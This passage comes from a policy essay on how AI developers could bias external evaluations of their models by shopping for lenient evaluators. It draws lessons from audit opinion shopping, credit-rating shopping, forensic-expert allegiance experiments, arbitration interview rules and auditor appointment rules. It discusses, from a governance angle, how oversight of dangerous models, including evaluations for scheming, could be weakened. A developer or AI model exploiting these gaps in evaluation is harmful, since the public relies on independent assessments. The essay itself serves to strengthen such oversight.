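The numbers in the example are invented, and σ and ρ would be hard to measure for AI evaluators. But evaluators in other fields differ even when they haven't been assigned a side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, reported field studies that strongly suggest such differences in assessments of psychopathy, legal sanity, fitness to stand trial and sex offenders' risk of reoffending. As for ρ, a developer can learn a good deal from an evaluator's published reports before any talks. Early talks matter to the extent that they help the developer better predict the evaluator's judgments.

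### Opinion shopping by companies

Accountants call the practice in the model *opinion shopping*. A company sounds out auditors and hires the one it expects to give the most favourable opinion, or dismisses its current auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion. Most unfavourable opinions warn that the company may not survive, and such a warning can lower its share price and make it harder to raise money.

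Researchers in early American studies concluded that opinion shopping was futile because the new auditor's first opinion was generally no better than the outgoing auditor's last. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, studied British companies and estimated what opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about keeping or replacing its auditor.

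Suppose a failing company has an 80% chance of another warning if it keeps its auditor and a 60% chance if it changes. Changing auditors cuts its risk by 20 percentage points, but most such companies will still receive a warning, so a comparison of old and new opinions will suggest that they gained nothing. Lennox found that the gap between the two predicted opinions was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes in the UK. When he left out companies that had kept their auditors, the effect seemed to vanish, which could explain why the American studies had missed it.

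Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the method to the United States, using 18,445 cases from 1996–98 in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. About 7% of the opinions were unfavourable. He estimated how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable opinion from its current auditor and from a new one, given its previous opinion, profits, debts, size and similar characteristics. Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when a new one seemed less likely to give an unfavourable opinion, even though American companies, unlike British ones, had to disclose auditor changes and recent disagreements promptly. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals.

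Seventeen per cent of 828 is about 140 dismissals among more than 19,000 cases, so this kind of shopping was rare. But the estimate leaves out companies that kept a lenient auditor for the same reason, which is also shopping by Lennox's definition.

The dismissals that Lennox attributed to opinion shopping came significantly later in the reporting period than others. Companies may have waited so that they could predict their current auditor's opinion more accurately or leave the new auditor less time to find problems, or they may have needed longer to find a compliant auditor. Board audit committees were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals than of others. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave, though the data do not show whether they resigned in protest or management pushed them out.

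This is good evidence of selection, but the role of early conversations is less clear. Lennox inferred the companies' motives from a statistical model and did not observe what they said to prospective auditors. A company could also have predicted opinions from an audit firm's reputation or from hints by its current auditor.

In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) later applied Lennox's method to a long series of Spanish data and also found that companies successfully shopped between audit firms. They found no sign of successful shopping between individual partners, the senior accountants in charge of an audit, although an earlier study had found it in China. These mixed findings are relevant to OpenAI's right to approve members of its assessors' teams. Choosing individuals can bias an audit in some markets, but the evidence doesn't show that it always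 does.

Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, are a more extreme case. A bond issuer may be able to see several finished ratings before deciding which to publish, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in the model. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows mathematically that published ratings can then be biased upwards even if every agency's estimate is unbiased. The agencies roughly agree on simple assets, so the issuer gains little by shopping for the best rating, but the incentive to shop grows as assets become more complex and the ratings differ more.

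This could explain the timing of the upward bias in ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp, writing for the policy research network CEPR, point out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the bias appeared only in the years before they wrote. If issuer payment had been the whole problem, the bias should probably have appeared much earlier.

*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that agencies with a favourable bias towards a company were more likely to rate its new bonds, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after they sold the bond. Both effects were strongest for complex bonds, and bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default.

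Two lessons probably carry over to AI. First, advanced models are hard to assess and experts disagree about how to do it, so developers have a lot of room to select a favourable evaluator. Second, adding evaluators will not solve the problem by itself. Skreta and Veldkamp found that competition among agencies makes the bias worse, as a larger k does in the simple model. More AI auditors could therefore do harm unless companies are stopped from shopping for favourable ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want the number of auditors to grow quickly, but they also call for standard terms of engagement that prevent such shopping.

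Secrecy about contacts makes shopping easier. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models an issuer that can hide a bad rating only if investors are unsure whether it obtained one. If investors know a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it, because they would suspect the worst if it stayed silent. Investors adjust for the average bias, but the ratings still become less informative and lead to worse investments. Similarly, readers of an AI evaluation could correct the score in the example by adding 6 points, but only if they knew that the developer had spoken to four evaluators and how much it had learned from them.

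### The forensic expert experiment

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini had found in real cases that the prosecution's experts gave the same offenders higher risk scores than the defence's experts did. Lawyers might have chosen experts who already favoured their side. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out this explanation in an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

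Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two widely used scoring instruments if they would return to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back three weeks later. A retired lawyer told about half of them, chosen at random, that he worked for the prosecution and the others that he worked for the defence. He spoke to them for 15 minutes in a way that suited his supposed side. Each expert then scored three or four offenders, and everyone had the same main files. Only four participants guessed that the job was not real.

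One of the instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, leaves considerable room for judgement. On each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about 3 points higher on average than the defence's experts did. This is a large gap, since two experts who use the instrument for research agree to within 2 points 92% of the time. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. The prosecution's score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of these pairs, whereas measurement error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

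The other instrument, the Static-99, is more standardised. The difference went in the same direction but was smaller.

The largest difference between the two groups' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. This is a large shift for a 15-minute talk, but it is an average, and not every expert showed bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

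The two groups differed in more than their side, so the result does not prove that people become loyal to whoever hires them. The lawyer had given each group a different talk, and the first account they heard may have affected their scores. He also hinted at future paid work for his agency, according to the researchers' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Both groups received the same fee, so the fee alone cannot explain the difference, but the hope of another job could have made experts want to please him. The experiment shows that a short meeting with one side can change experts' scores without any selection of experts. It does not separate the effects of goodwill, a one-sided briefing and the prospect of repeat business.

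An AI evaluator usually meets all three at once, so their combined effect may be more relevant in practice. But these experts scored files alone and did not expect anyone to compare their work, while an AI evaluator works in a team, often for weeks, and publishes under its own name. An AI developer also has no opponent who hires a second evaluator, so there is no second set of scores that could reveal a gap.

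The experts judged their own bias poorly. In follow-up surveys, everyone who replied agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An evaluator's sincere statement that its client did not influence it is therefore weak evidence of independence.

Selection can add to these effects outside the laboratory, and experts do some of the selecting when they choose whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which parties they would work for in cases that could end in a death sentence. Sixty-eight per cent would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for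 the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would refuse only the defence. The 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any party, although there were just 18 of them.

Something similar could happen in AI if the researchers most critical of AI companies refuse to work with them. The remaining candidates would be more sympathetic to the companies on average, even before the developer chose anyone. The model's assumption that the average candidate is right would then be too optimistic.

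### Later experiments

The effect does not appear everywhere. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, which found nearly the opposite of what that title suggests. They told 100 experts on witness reliability that either the prosecution or the defence, chosen at random, wanted their help. They then showed each expert a police interview with a child who might have been abused, either a version with highly suggestive questions or a much better one.

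When the child's interview was badly flawed, the experts focused on much the same points whichever side had approached them. When it was better, they planned to emphasise points in court that favoured their own side. But their side did not significantly change how they rated the interview's quality or the child's accuracy. An evaluator's conclusions could therefore be sound even if its report gives more space to evidence that helps its client.

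McAuliff and Arter think confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, explains part of the result. Nobody had given the experts a theory to test, but they seem to have formed their own from knowing who was asking.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found an even weaker effect. They recruited 159 psychologists and students in Germany who knew how to assess the credibility of witnesses. Participants received a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then read the same ambiguous case. The defence and the alleged victim's lawyer stressed their own positions, while the court mentioned evidence on both sides.

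Participants' credibility ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly between the three clients (p = 0.060). The evidence they considered most important differed slightly (p = 0.047), with participants who worked for the defence choosing more evidence against the witness than those who worked for the victim's lawyer. The defence group also found the case easier than participants who had received the court's balanced letter. This fits the idea that a one-sided first account makes an ambiguous case look simple, but the researchers had not predicted this difference and would need to repeat the test.

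Half of the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several competing explanations, but this made no significant difference to their ratings or their choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters from opposing parties. The letters produced allegiance in one set but not the other. Telling people to consider the opposing evidence did not remove the bias where it occurred.

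These results make it hard to estimate the size of the allegiance effect with a single number. The effect was large when experts met a lawyer in person, received real fees and could hope for more work. It was small or absent in the German online study, where people read letters for a voucher of a few euros. This suggests that personal contact or future income matters more than written arguments. But the German study also used a different task, and many of its participants were students. It recruited fewer people than planned, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

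Field evidence also suggests that evaluators favour the side that hires them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators, who reported and interpreted the same kind of risk score differently depending on which side usually hired them. The survey was not an experiment, so the difference may exist because lawyers chose evaluators who already had these habits.

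None of these studies tested whether early commitment biases an evaluator. The experts learned who wanted their help, but nobody asked them to tell the client what they expected to find before they began. It seems plausible that an evaluator who had promised good news would find it hard to report bad news, but the evidence for this mechanism is much weaker than the evidence for selection or allegiance.

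### The case for early contact

Banning all contact before the contract would probably make evaluations worse. An evaluator without the skill to bring out a dangerous ability will report that it found none, and readers may wrongly conclude that the model does not have that ability. A developer therefore needs to ask whether an evaluator has done similar work, what tools it has and who would do the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They suggest that several organisations combine if one does not have enough, which would be hard to arrange without talking beforehand.

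The evaluator needs information too. It cannot check for conflicts of interest until it knows whose model it will examine and why. It has to find out whether it can do the work in the time available, especially when a developer allows only a few days. For tests of biological or hacking abilities, the two sides must also agree on who may see dangerous material and where to keep it. Brundage and colleagues propose that some members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive information on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and the two sides have to work out such arrangements beforehand.

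In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed audit systems in other industries and concluded that good audits require auditors to be selected and paid independently and to have access to the relevant data and systems. A complete ban on early contact would protect auditors' independence but reduce their access.

It makes more sense to separate practical matters from the likely findings. As a rough test, a question is practical if the developer would need the answer even if it did not care how the evaluation turned out. The invented questions below show how asking about a legitimate subject can become a way to find out the likely result.

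| Subject | Practical question | Question about the likely findings |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Which models have you tested for hacking skills, and with what tools? | How dangerous would you expect a model like ours to be? |
| Conflicts | Does anyone on your team hold shares in us or in a competitor? | What does your team think of our safety record? |
| Feasibility | How many days and how much computing power do you need? | Do you expect to find anything that would delay the release? |
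| Access | Who will handle dangerous outputs, and where will you store them? | Would you need the training records if the first results looked good? |

Arbitration places limits on interviews with prospective arbitrators. Such limits are harder to set for AI evaluation, because the choice of method can affect the result. A developer has good reason to ask what an evaluator would count as evidence of scheming, since the answer determines which records the evaluator will need. But the answer also reveals how strict the evaluator is, so a developer that asks four candidates the same question can choose the most lenient.

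A written record of early contact would make it easier to tell practical questions from the others. The developer could send every candidate the same questions and later disclose how many it approached. The evaluator could publish its standards and refuse to discuss likely findings. These steps would limit what a developer can learn in private, but they would not reduce ρ to zero, because the developer could still read evaluators' earlier reports and hire the one whose standards it prefers.

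## What arbitration allows before an appointment

A party choosing an arbitrator needs to know whether a candidate is competent, and would also like to know how the candidate will decide. Arbitrators have had written rules about this since at least the 1970s.

In arbitration, two parties agree to have private individuals decide their dispute instead of a court. The arbitrators hear both sides and issue a decision, called an award, which binds the parties and which courts will usually enforce. Businesses use arbitration for contract disputes, and foreign investors use it for claims against states.

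Many tribunals have three members. Each party appoints one, and either the two appointees, the parties together or an outside institution chooses the third, who presides. Parties can also appoint members of larger tribunals. When Croatia and Slovenia submitted their border dispute to five arbitrators, each state appointed one of its own nationals, according to a lecture on the website of the Singapore Judiciary (2016).

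Arbitrators have a judge's power to decide, but most of them hold other jobs, and parties often pick them from their own trade for their special knowledge. An arbitrator who knows the construction business, for example, has probably met some builders and may have opinions about how builders behave. *The Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* (2004), from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the American Bar Association, therefore allows arbitrators to hold views on general issues that are likely to come up, as long as they have not prejudged the specific questions of fact or law they will have to decide.

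### The rules on interviews

Practitioners once debated heatedly whether a party should interview candidates for arbitrator. By 2013 a request for an interview was unremarkable, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Getting to Know You* (2013). Four professional and international bodies have written rules for these interviews.

The International Bar Association's guidelines on party representation (IBA, 2013) are written for the lawyers who question possible arbitrators. Under these guidelines, a lawyer should not discuss a case with an arbitrator *ex parte*, meaning without the presence or knowledge of the other side. The main exception allows a party's lawyer to find out whether a possible appointee is suitable and available. The lawyer may describe the dispute in general terms, but should not ask what the candidate thinks about its substance.

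The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body in London, gives candidates much more practical advice in *Interviews for Prospective Arbitrators* (2015). The American Arbitration Association's code also covers candidates, mainly in American commercial cases. For disputes between investors and states, the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute Resolution* in 2023 and published it in 2024.

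| Rules | Permitted topics | Barred topics | Records and disclosure of the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, for lawyers | Expertise, experience, ability, availability, willingness, conflicts of interest | Candidate's views on the substance | No specific rule |
| CIArb, for candidates | Experience, expertise, availability, general approach to procedure, sometimes fees | Specific facts, the parties' arguments, the merits, the candidate's views on them | Candidate takes notes; no general duty to disclose |
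| AAA, for candidates and arbitrators | Suitability, availability, names of those involved, general nature of the case | The merits | No specific rule for neutral arbitrators |
| UNCITRAL, for candidates and arbitrators | Expertise, experience, competence, skills, availability, conflicts of interest, expected fees | Any issue of procedure or substance that is likely to arise | No specific rule |

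These rules let a party ask a candidate about availability, experience and conflicts of interest, but not about the merits, meaning who is right. They differ on questions about procedure. In a hypothetical on Kluwer Arbitration Blog, a party at a "speed-dating" event for arbitrators asks whether a tribunal should settle decisive issues at the outset. CIArb's guideline lets a candidate discuss such a question in general terms, but UNCITRAL's code forbids it if anyone could reasonably expect the issue to arise in the case.

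UNCITRAL's rule is safer because a party with a weak claim would want an arbitrator who dislikes dismissing claims early, and could find one by asking a question that never mentions the claim. But the rule is also harder to apply. UNCITRAL acknowledges in its commentary that the issues in a case are often difficult to predict, and advises candidates to avoid discussing the merits or whether the tribunal has the power to hear the case.

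A party can learn a good deal about a candidate without asking, because no rule could stop its lawyer from reading the candidate's books, articles and conference papers. The IBA also lists these among the proper subjects of an interview.

CIArb also regulates the setting. The candidate and the party should agree in advance on an agenda and on who will attend. They should meet in the candidate's office or another neutral business location, not a restaurant or bar. Thirty minutes should be enough for most interviews, because a longer conversation is more likely to stray. The candidate may accept travel expenses but no fee, gift or meal. These rules limit goodwill as well as the exchange of information, and they are much stricter than what many professionals would regard as normal hospitality.

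Candidates for the chair need more protection, since the chair often has the deciding vote. CIArb advises them to accept only a joint interview with all the parties. The interview may go ahead without a party that had reasonable notice and did not object, but the candidate should take notes and send them to everyone promptly after the appointment. A party may, however, discuss possible chairs with the arbitrator it has appointed.

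In the previous edition of its guideline, CIArb told ordinary party-appointed arbitrators to tape the interview and give the tape to the other party as early as possible. It dropped this rule because this was no longer the practice in most jurisdictions. CIArb now recommends that candidates take notes, mainly so that they can answer a later accusation, and it recognises no general duty to disclose that the interview took place or what was said.

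A tape let the absent party check what the others had said. Notes are a weaker safeguard, because the candidate writes them and usually decides whether anyone else sees them. The opposing party may not know that the interview took place.

### A proper and an improper interview

Suppose a builder finishes a hospital wing four months late and blames a flood. The contract excuses flood delays if the builder gives notice within 14 days, but the builder took 23. The hospital demands compensation. The builder's lawyer wants to interview an engineer who has worked as an arbitrator for ten years.

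In the proper version, the engineer first asks for the arbitration agreement and the names of the companies and people involved, and checks for conflicts of interest. She and the lawyer agree in writing on a four-item agenda and meet at her office for half an hour. The lawyer says the case concerns a delay in building a hospital. He asks how many construction cases she has decided, whether she understands building schedules, whether she could attend a two-week hearing in March, and how she usually keeps hearings on time. She answers and notes down what they discussed.

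The lawyer has learned that she is experienced and available, and perhaps that she is impatient with long speeches, but nothing directly about late notices.

The improper version of the meeting can have the same setting, agenda and length. The lawyer mentions that his client lost four months to a terrible flood and that the hospital is now hiding behind a technicality. He recalls an article in which the engineer criticised strict deadlines for notices, then asks how she would generally view a builder whose notice was nine days late. She replies that nine days should hardly defeat an honest claim.

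CIArb tells candidates to refuse even hypothetical questions that test their position on an issue likely to arise, so phrasing the question in general terms does not make it acceptable. The lawyer has also presented one side's account and argued for it. By answering, the engineer has told him how she would probably decide the central issue, and she may later find it awkward to decide otherwise. The exchange could produce three of the effects that can also bias an AI evaluation: selection, a one-sided first account and commitment.

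She should have refused to answer. If she concluded that the lawyer wanted a partisan arbitrator, CIArb would advise her to consider ending the interview and declining the appointment.

Some questions fall between the two versions and are harder to judge. The lawyer might ask the candidate whether she reads contracts strictly, without mentioning floods or dates. That sounds like a question about her general approach, but in this dispute a strict reading would probably defeat the builder's claim. A careful candidate would refuse this question too, but she would need to know enough about the dispute to see why it mattered, and the rules deliberately keep her from knowing much.

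### What candidates must disclose

Rules on interviews limit what a candidate and a party may say to each other. Candidates also have a separate duty to disclose existing ties. Under the AAA's code, anyone a party asks to serve should disclose financial interests, relevant relationships and prior knowledge of the dispute before accepting, and this duty continues throughout the case. An arbitrator who cannot disclose a tie because it is confidential must obtain consent or withdraw.

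The most detailed guidance comes from the IBA's guidelines on conflicts of interest. An arbitrator must disclose anything that may raise doubts in the parties' eyes, but must step down only if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would think it likely that something other than the merits might influence the decision. The threshold for disclosure is lower so that the parties can judge the tie for themselves, and disclosing a tie is not an admission of bias.

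To make these tests easier to apply, the IBA (2024) sorts common situations into coloured lists:

- The Red List contains serious conflicts. Some of them rule an arbitrator out even if both parties agree, for instance when the arbitrator is a director of one party or earns significant income from regularly advising it. For others, such as having given advice on the dispute, the arbitrator may serve if all the parties know of the conflict and expressly accept it.
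- The Orange List contains ties that the arbitrator must disclose. The parties accept them if nobody objects in time.
- The Green List contains ties that need no disclosure, such as belonging to the same professional association as another arbitrator.

Under the IBA's Green List, an arbitrator need not disclose an interview before her appointment if it covered only her availability, her qualifications or the names of possible chairs, apart from a basic explanation of the case. Aceris Law's *Comparison of 2014 and 2024 IBA Guidelines* (2024) shows that the exemption also does not cover interviews that discussed procedural aspects of the dispute. But the arbitrator herself decides whether the interview met these conditions.

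Under the Orange List of the IBA (2024), arbitrators must disclose repeat appointments if, within the past three years, the same party or a company in its group has appointed them at least twice, or the same law firm has appointed them more than three times. In the disputes UNCITRAL's code covers, candidates must disclose every appointment by a party or its lawyers in the past five years.

Suppose the builder appointed the engineer once two years ago and once four years ago. The IBA's Orange List would not automatically require her to disclose either appointment, because only one falls within its three-year period, although the IBA warns that older appointments may also need disclosure in some circumstances. If the parties had agreed to apply UNCITRAL's code, she would have to disclose both.

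Shipping, sport and commodities have few qualified arbitrators, so parties often appoint the same people. The IBA's 2014 guidelines did not require arbitrators in such fields to disclose repeat appointments if all the parties should have known of this custom. Under the 2024 version, as Aceris Law's comparison shows, disclosure "may still be desirable" even in these fields, though its scope and the consequences may differ.

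Neither the IBA nor UNCITRAL limits how often a party may appoint the same arbitrator. An arbitrator who earns significant income from the builder's repeated appointments can judge its case if she discloses them and nobody successfully objects. This seems inconsistent with the Red List, which bars a consultant who earns just as much from regularly advising the builder, even if the hospital consents.

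One reason to treat advisers and arbitrators differently is that an adviser owes loyalty to the client, whereas an arbitrator owes both parties a fair decision. Another is that in institutional cases the institution usually sets the arbitrator's fee. But both may hope for more work from the builder. UNCITRAL's code addresses this directly by forbidding arbitrators to let a "prospective" financial or professional relationship influence them, though an outsider can hardly tell whether an arbitrator has obeyed.

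UNCITRAL bars a former arbitrator from acting as a lawyer or expert witness in another investment case involving the same party for three years after a case, unless the parties to the dispute agree. The restriction does not stop the party from appointing the same person as an arbitrator again.

### How a challenge works

The opposing party enforces most of these rules by challenging an arbitrator it distrusts. Under the IBA's guidelines, it has 30 days to object after it receives a disclosure or otherwise learns of a possible conflict. If it stays silent, it loses the right to object on those grounds, unless the conflict is on the Red List, where silence never counts as acceptance. Since 2024, a party also counts as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed, according to Aceris Law's comparison.

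The hospital could easily find the engineer's article and perhaps some of her past cases, but no reasonable enquiry would have revealed what she told the builder's lawyer in her office.

If the engineer refuses to step down, someone else has to rule on the challenge, which may be the institution that administers the arbitration or a court, depending on the rules that govern the case. Under the IBA's test, the hospital has to show that a reasonable person who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts, but it does not have to prove that the engineer is in fact biased. An interview alone would not be enough, but CIArb accepts that a conversation that went beyond the proper topics could be.

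Failing to disclose a tie does not automatically disqualify an arbitrator either. Under the IBA and UNCITRAL guidelines, the test is whether the tie itself raises justifiable doubts. Otherwise, a long and expensive case could fail because an arbitrator forgot a trivial contact. UNCITRAL's commentary adds that a failure to disclose may still be evidence of bias when considered with the other circumstances. The AAA takes a sterner tone in a notice to its own arbitrators titled *Failure to Disclose May Lead to Removal*.

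If the challenge succeeds during the case, the arbitrator leaves, a replacement usually takes over, and the tribunal may have to repeat some of its work. The IBA insists on the same test at every stage, so an arbitrator cannot stay on merely because leaving would be inconvenient.

After the award, the losing party can ask a court to set it aside or refuse to enforce it. If the court sets the award aside, the winner loses its binding decision and the parties may have to arbitrate again. If the dispute returns to the same arbitrators, the IBA expects a new round of disclosure. A breach of a professional code is not enough by itself to have an award set aside or refused enforcement. The AAA states that its code creates no new grounds for courts to review awards, so the losing party must rely on the law that applies to the arbitration.

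This gives the builder a selfish reason not to let its lawyer extract a promise from the engineer. If the hospital finds out, the builder could win the case and then lose the award. The threat is effective because the hospital has the motive and often the money to investigate, whereas an AI developer that hires an evaluator has no such opponent.

The IBA notes that parties can also use challenges to delay a case or to deprive the other side of the arbitrator it wanted. Disclosing every slight acquaintance would give such parties more material for challenges, which the Green List exists partly to prevent.

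### Whether the rules are enough

An arbitrator can follow every rule and still favour the party that appointed them. Parties choose arbitrators to win, and they can read a candidate's record before speaking to them. Two bodies of research suggest that this matters, but neither shows how often it changes the outcome of a case.

The Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined dissenting opinions in investment arbitrations. He found that dissents by party-appointed arbitrators overwhelmingly favored the losing party that had appointed them.

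Chance can hardly explain this pattern. If appointment didn't affect how arbitrators voted, then in cases with a clear winner, the winner's appointee would dissent about as often as the loser's. Ten dissents in a row from the loser's appointee would then be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or roughly one in a thousand.

But the pattern does not show that the dissenters breached their duty. An investor will look for an arbitrator who reads treaties broadly, and a state will look for one who reads them narrowly. Both arbitrators may sincerely hold these views and, if so, would have voted the same way whoever had appointed them. Dissents also give no direct evidence about unanimous awards, in which arbitrators often vote against the party that appointed them.

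Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev tried to separate selection from loyalty with survey experiments on arbitration professionals. They gave participants a hypothetical case and told them which party had appointed them, choosing the party at random to rule out selection. Participants tended to favour that party.

This result agrees with the experiment on forensic psychologists, and it is more relevant here because the participants knew arbitration. But it comes from a survey, in which no money was at stake and the participants did not have to defend their decisions to two colleagues who had read the same file. A real tribunal might correct some of the bias, or the prospect of another appointment might make it worse.

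The Swedish-French arbitrator Jan Paulsson argued in a 2010 lecture that arbitration depends on both parties trusting the tribunal, and that an arbitrator picked by one party alone cannot provide that trust. Each side tries to place a friend on the tribunal, so each has reason to distrust the other's choice. Paulsson wanted the parties to choose all the arbitrators jointly, or a neutral institution to choose them.

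Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg defended the right of parties to appoint arbitrators, arguing that it is one of the main reasons parties trust arbitration. A state defending its laws before three arbitrators may accept defeat more readily if it chose one of them. Defenders also point out that arbitral institutions have favourites and interests of their own. They add that an openly partisan arbitrator soon loses the chair's respect, so a sensible party will appoint someone with a reputation for fairness.

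The argument about reputation is convincing for crude partisanship but less so for a slight, sincere leaning, which the chair might not notice and which would be just as useful to the party. The argument about trust is strongest in a private dispute between two companies, since only they are affected by the award. In investment cases, the public may have to pay. When the UN General Assembly recommended UNCITRAL's code, it noted that doubts about the independence of some arbitrators had often led to criticism of the whole system.

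The best defence of party appointment is probably that both sides do it. In the simple model of selection, a party that chose the most favourable of four candidates, with ρ = 0.6, moved the expected result by about 6 points. If the other party does the same in the opposite direction, the two leanings cancel out on average. If it knows its candidates less well, with ρ = 0.3, its appointee leans by only about 3 points, and the average of the three arbitrators, including a neutral chair, shifts by about 1 point.

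These figures are only a rough guide, because tribunals vote rather than simply averaging their members' opinions. When the two appointees disagree, the chair usually decides, so a biased chair would do far more damage than a biased appointee. Allowing private interviews with appointees but requiring joint ones for the chair therefore makes sense. Without a second party, however, nothing offsets the first party's 6 points.

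In some American domestic arbitrations, all the parties expect their appointees to take sides. The AAA's code presumes that every arbitrator is neutral but lets the parties agree otherwise. Openly partisan arbitrators "may be predisposed toward the party who appointed them", but they must still act in good faith, avoid delaying tactics and make no knowingly false statements to the other arbitrators.

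They may also discuss the case with the party that appointed them, if they first tell everyone that they intend to. They must disclose that any such discussions took place before the appointment, but need not disclose what anyone said. This arrangement would be a poor way to obtain three independent judgements, but it helps the chair decide how much weight to give the other two arbitrators' views, and the parties don't have to pretend that those two are independent.

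### Screened selection

Some reformers would keep the parties' right to choose but hide the choice from the arbitrators. CPR, a dispute resolution institute in New York, offers a procedure of this kind called *screened selection*. The institute gives the parties a list of candidates, and each party selects an arbitrator. The institute then asks the candidates whether they are available and have any conflicts, and passes their answers on to the parties. It does not tell the candidates which party chose them, and the parties may not tell them either.

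If blind appointment works, arbitrators do not know which party appointed them, so they cannot favour that party in return. No lawyer interviews them beforehand, so none can give them a one-sided account or obtain a promise. The hope of another appointment is also a weaker motive, since they cannot be sure whom to please. Puig and Strezhnev's result is a good argument for trying blind appointment, because their participants' bias depended on being told who had appointed them.

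Even with the screen, the builder can read the engineer's article on late notices and choose her for it. She will bring the same opinions to the case whether or not she knows who picked her. In the model, the screen removes what the party would have learned in the interview, but not what it knows from the candidate's record.

The engineer may also guess which side appointed her. A candidate who has criticised strict deadlines for years will suspect that she was chosen by the builder, not the hospital. Guessing could be even easier in investment arbitration, where some arbitrators have a reputation for siding with investors and others with states. An arbitrator who guesses wrongly might even lean towards the party that did not appoint her.

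The parties also lose the chance to test a candidate's command of the language or grasp of the subject in conversation, and have to rely on written records and the institution's enquiries. The institution could put neutral questions to every candidate and send both parties the answers, which would replace much of an interview. But this would not give the parties the personal impression of a candidate that makes some of them value the right to appoint, and a party that distrusts the institution might prefer to keep its half-hour interview in the candidate's office.

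## How financial audit controls appointment and long engagements

In a financial audit, the company chooses an accounting firm, pays it to check the accounts and usually hires it again the following year. There is no second party with a reason to watch whom the company appoints, as there is in arbitration. Financial auditors have had decades to develop rules for the appointment and the years that follow.

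Investors and lenders rely on an auditor's opinion of whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what listed companies disclose, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for these companies' auditors and inspects their audits.

### Before the appointment

Managers once had a large say in who audited their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the power to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor to the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. The EU's Regulation 537/2014 has similar rules for "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Their audit committees normally have to hold a tender, recommend at least two firms and state which one they prefer.

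These rules address the threat that a company will select a lenient auditor. Directors answer to shareholders, who could lose a lot of money if the accounts are false, so they have some reason to want a strict auditor. An AI developer's board has less reason to want a strict evaluator, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares. Audit committees also failed to stop the opinion shopping that Lennox found in the United States in the 1990s, though they did not yet have the legal power to choose the auditor.

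The auditor must also disclose its ties to the company. Before a firm accepts a new client, Rule 3526 in the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards* requires it to describe to the audit committee, in writing, every relationship with the company or its senior financial staff that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence". The firm must also discuss the possible effects with the committee and keep a record of the discussion. It must repeat these steps at least once a year, when it must also confirm in writing that it is independent.

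Rule 3526 resembles an arbitrator's duty of disclosure, but the auditor has to renew the disclosure every year, which suits a relationship that may last for decades. The auditor discloses to the client's audit committee and not to investors, whereas an arbitrator discloses to both parties. A breach of the independence rules doesn't always end the audit. In 2019 the PCAOB's staff issued guidance for cases in which the firm and the committee both conclude that the auditor can continue despite a breach, as WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) explains.

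The PCAOB's standards also require a firm to question the previous auditor before it takes over an audit. The new firm asks whether the managers seem honest, whether they disagreed with the old auditor about the accounts, and why the old auditor thinks the company is changing firms. The old auditor is bound by confidentiality and needs the company's permission to answer. If the company refuses, the new firm must consider what the refusal implies before it accepts the job. This makes it hard for a company that wants to get rid of a strict auditor to hide the reason from the next one.

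### Disclosing talks with the new auditor

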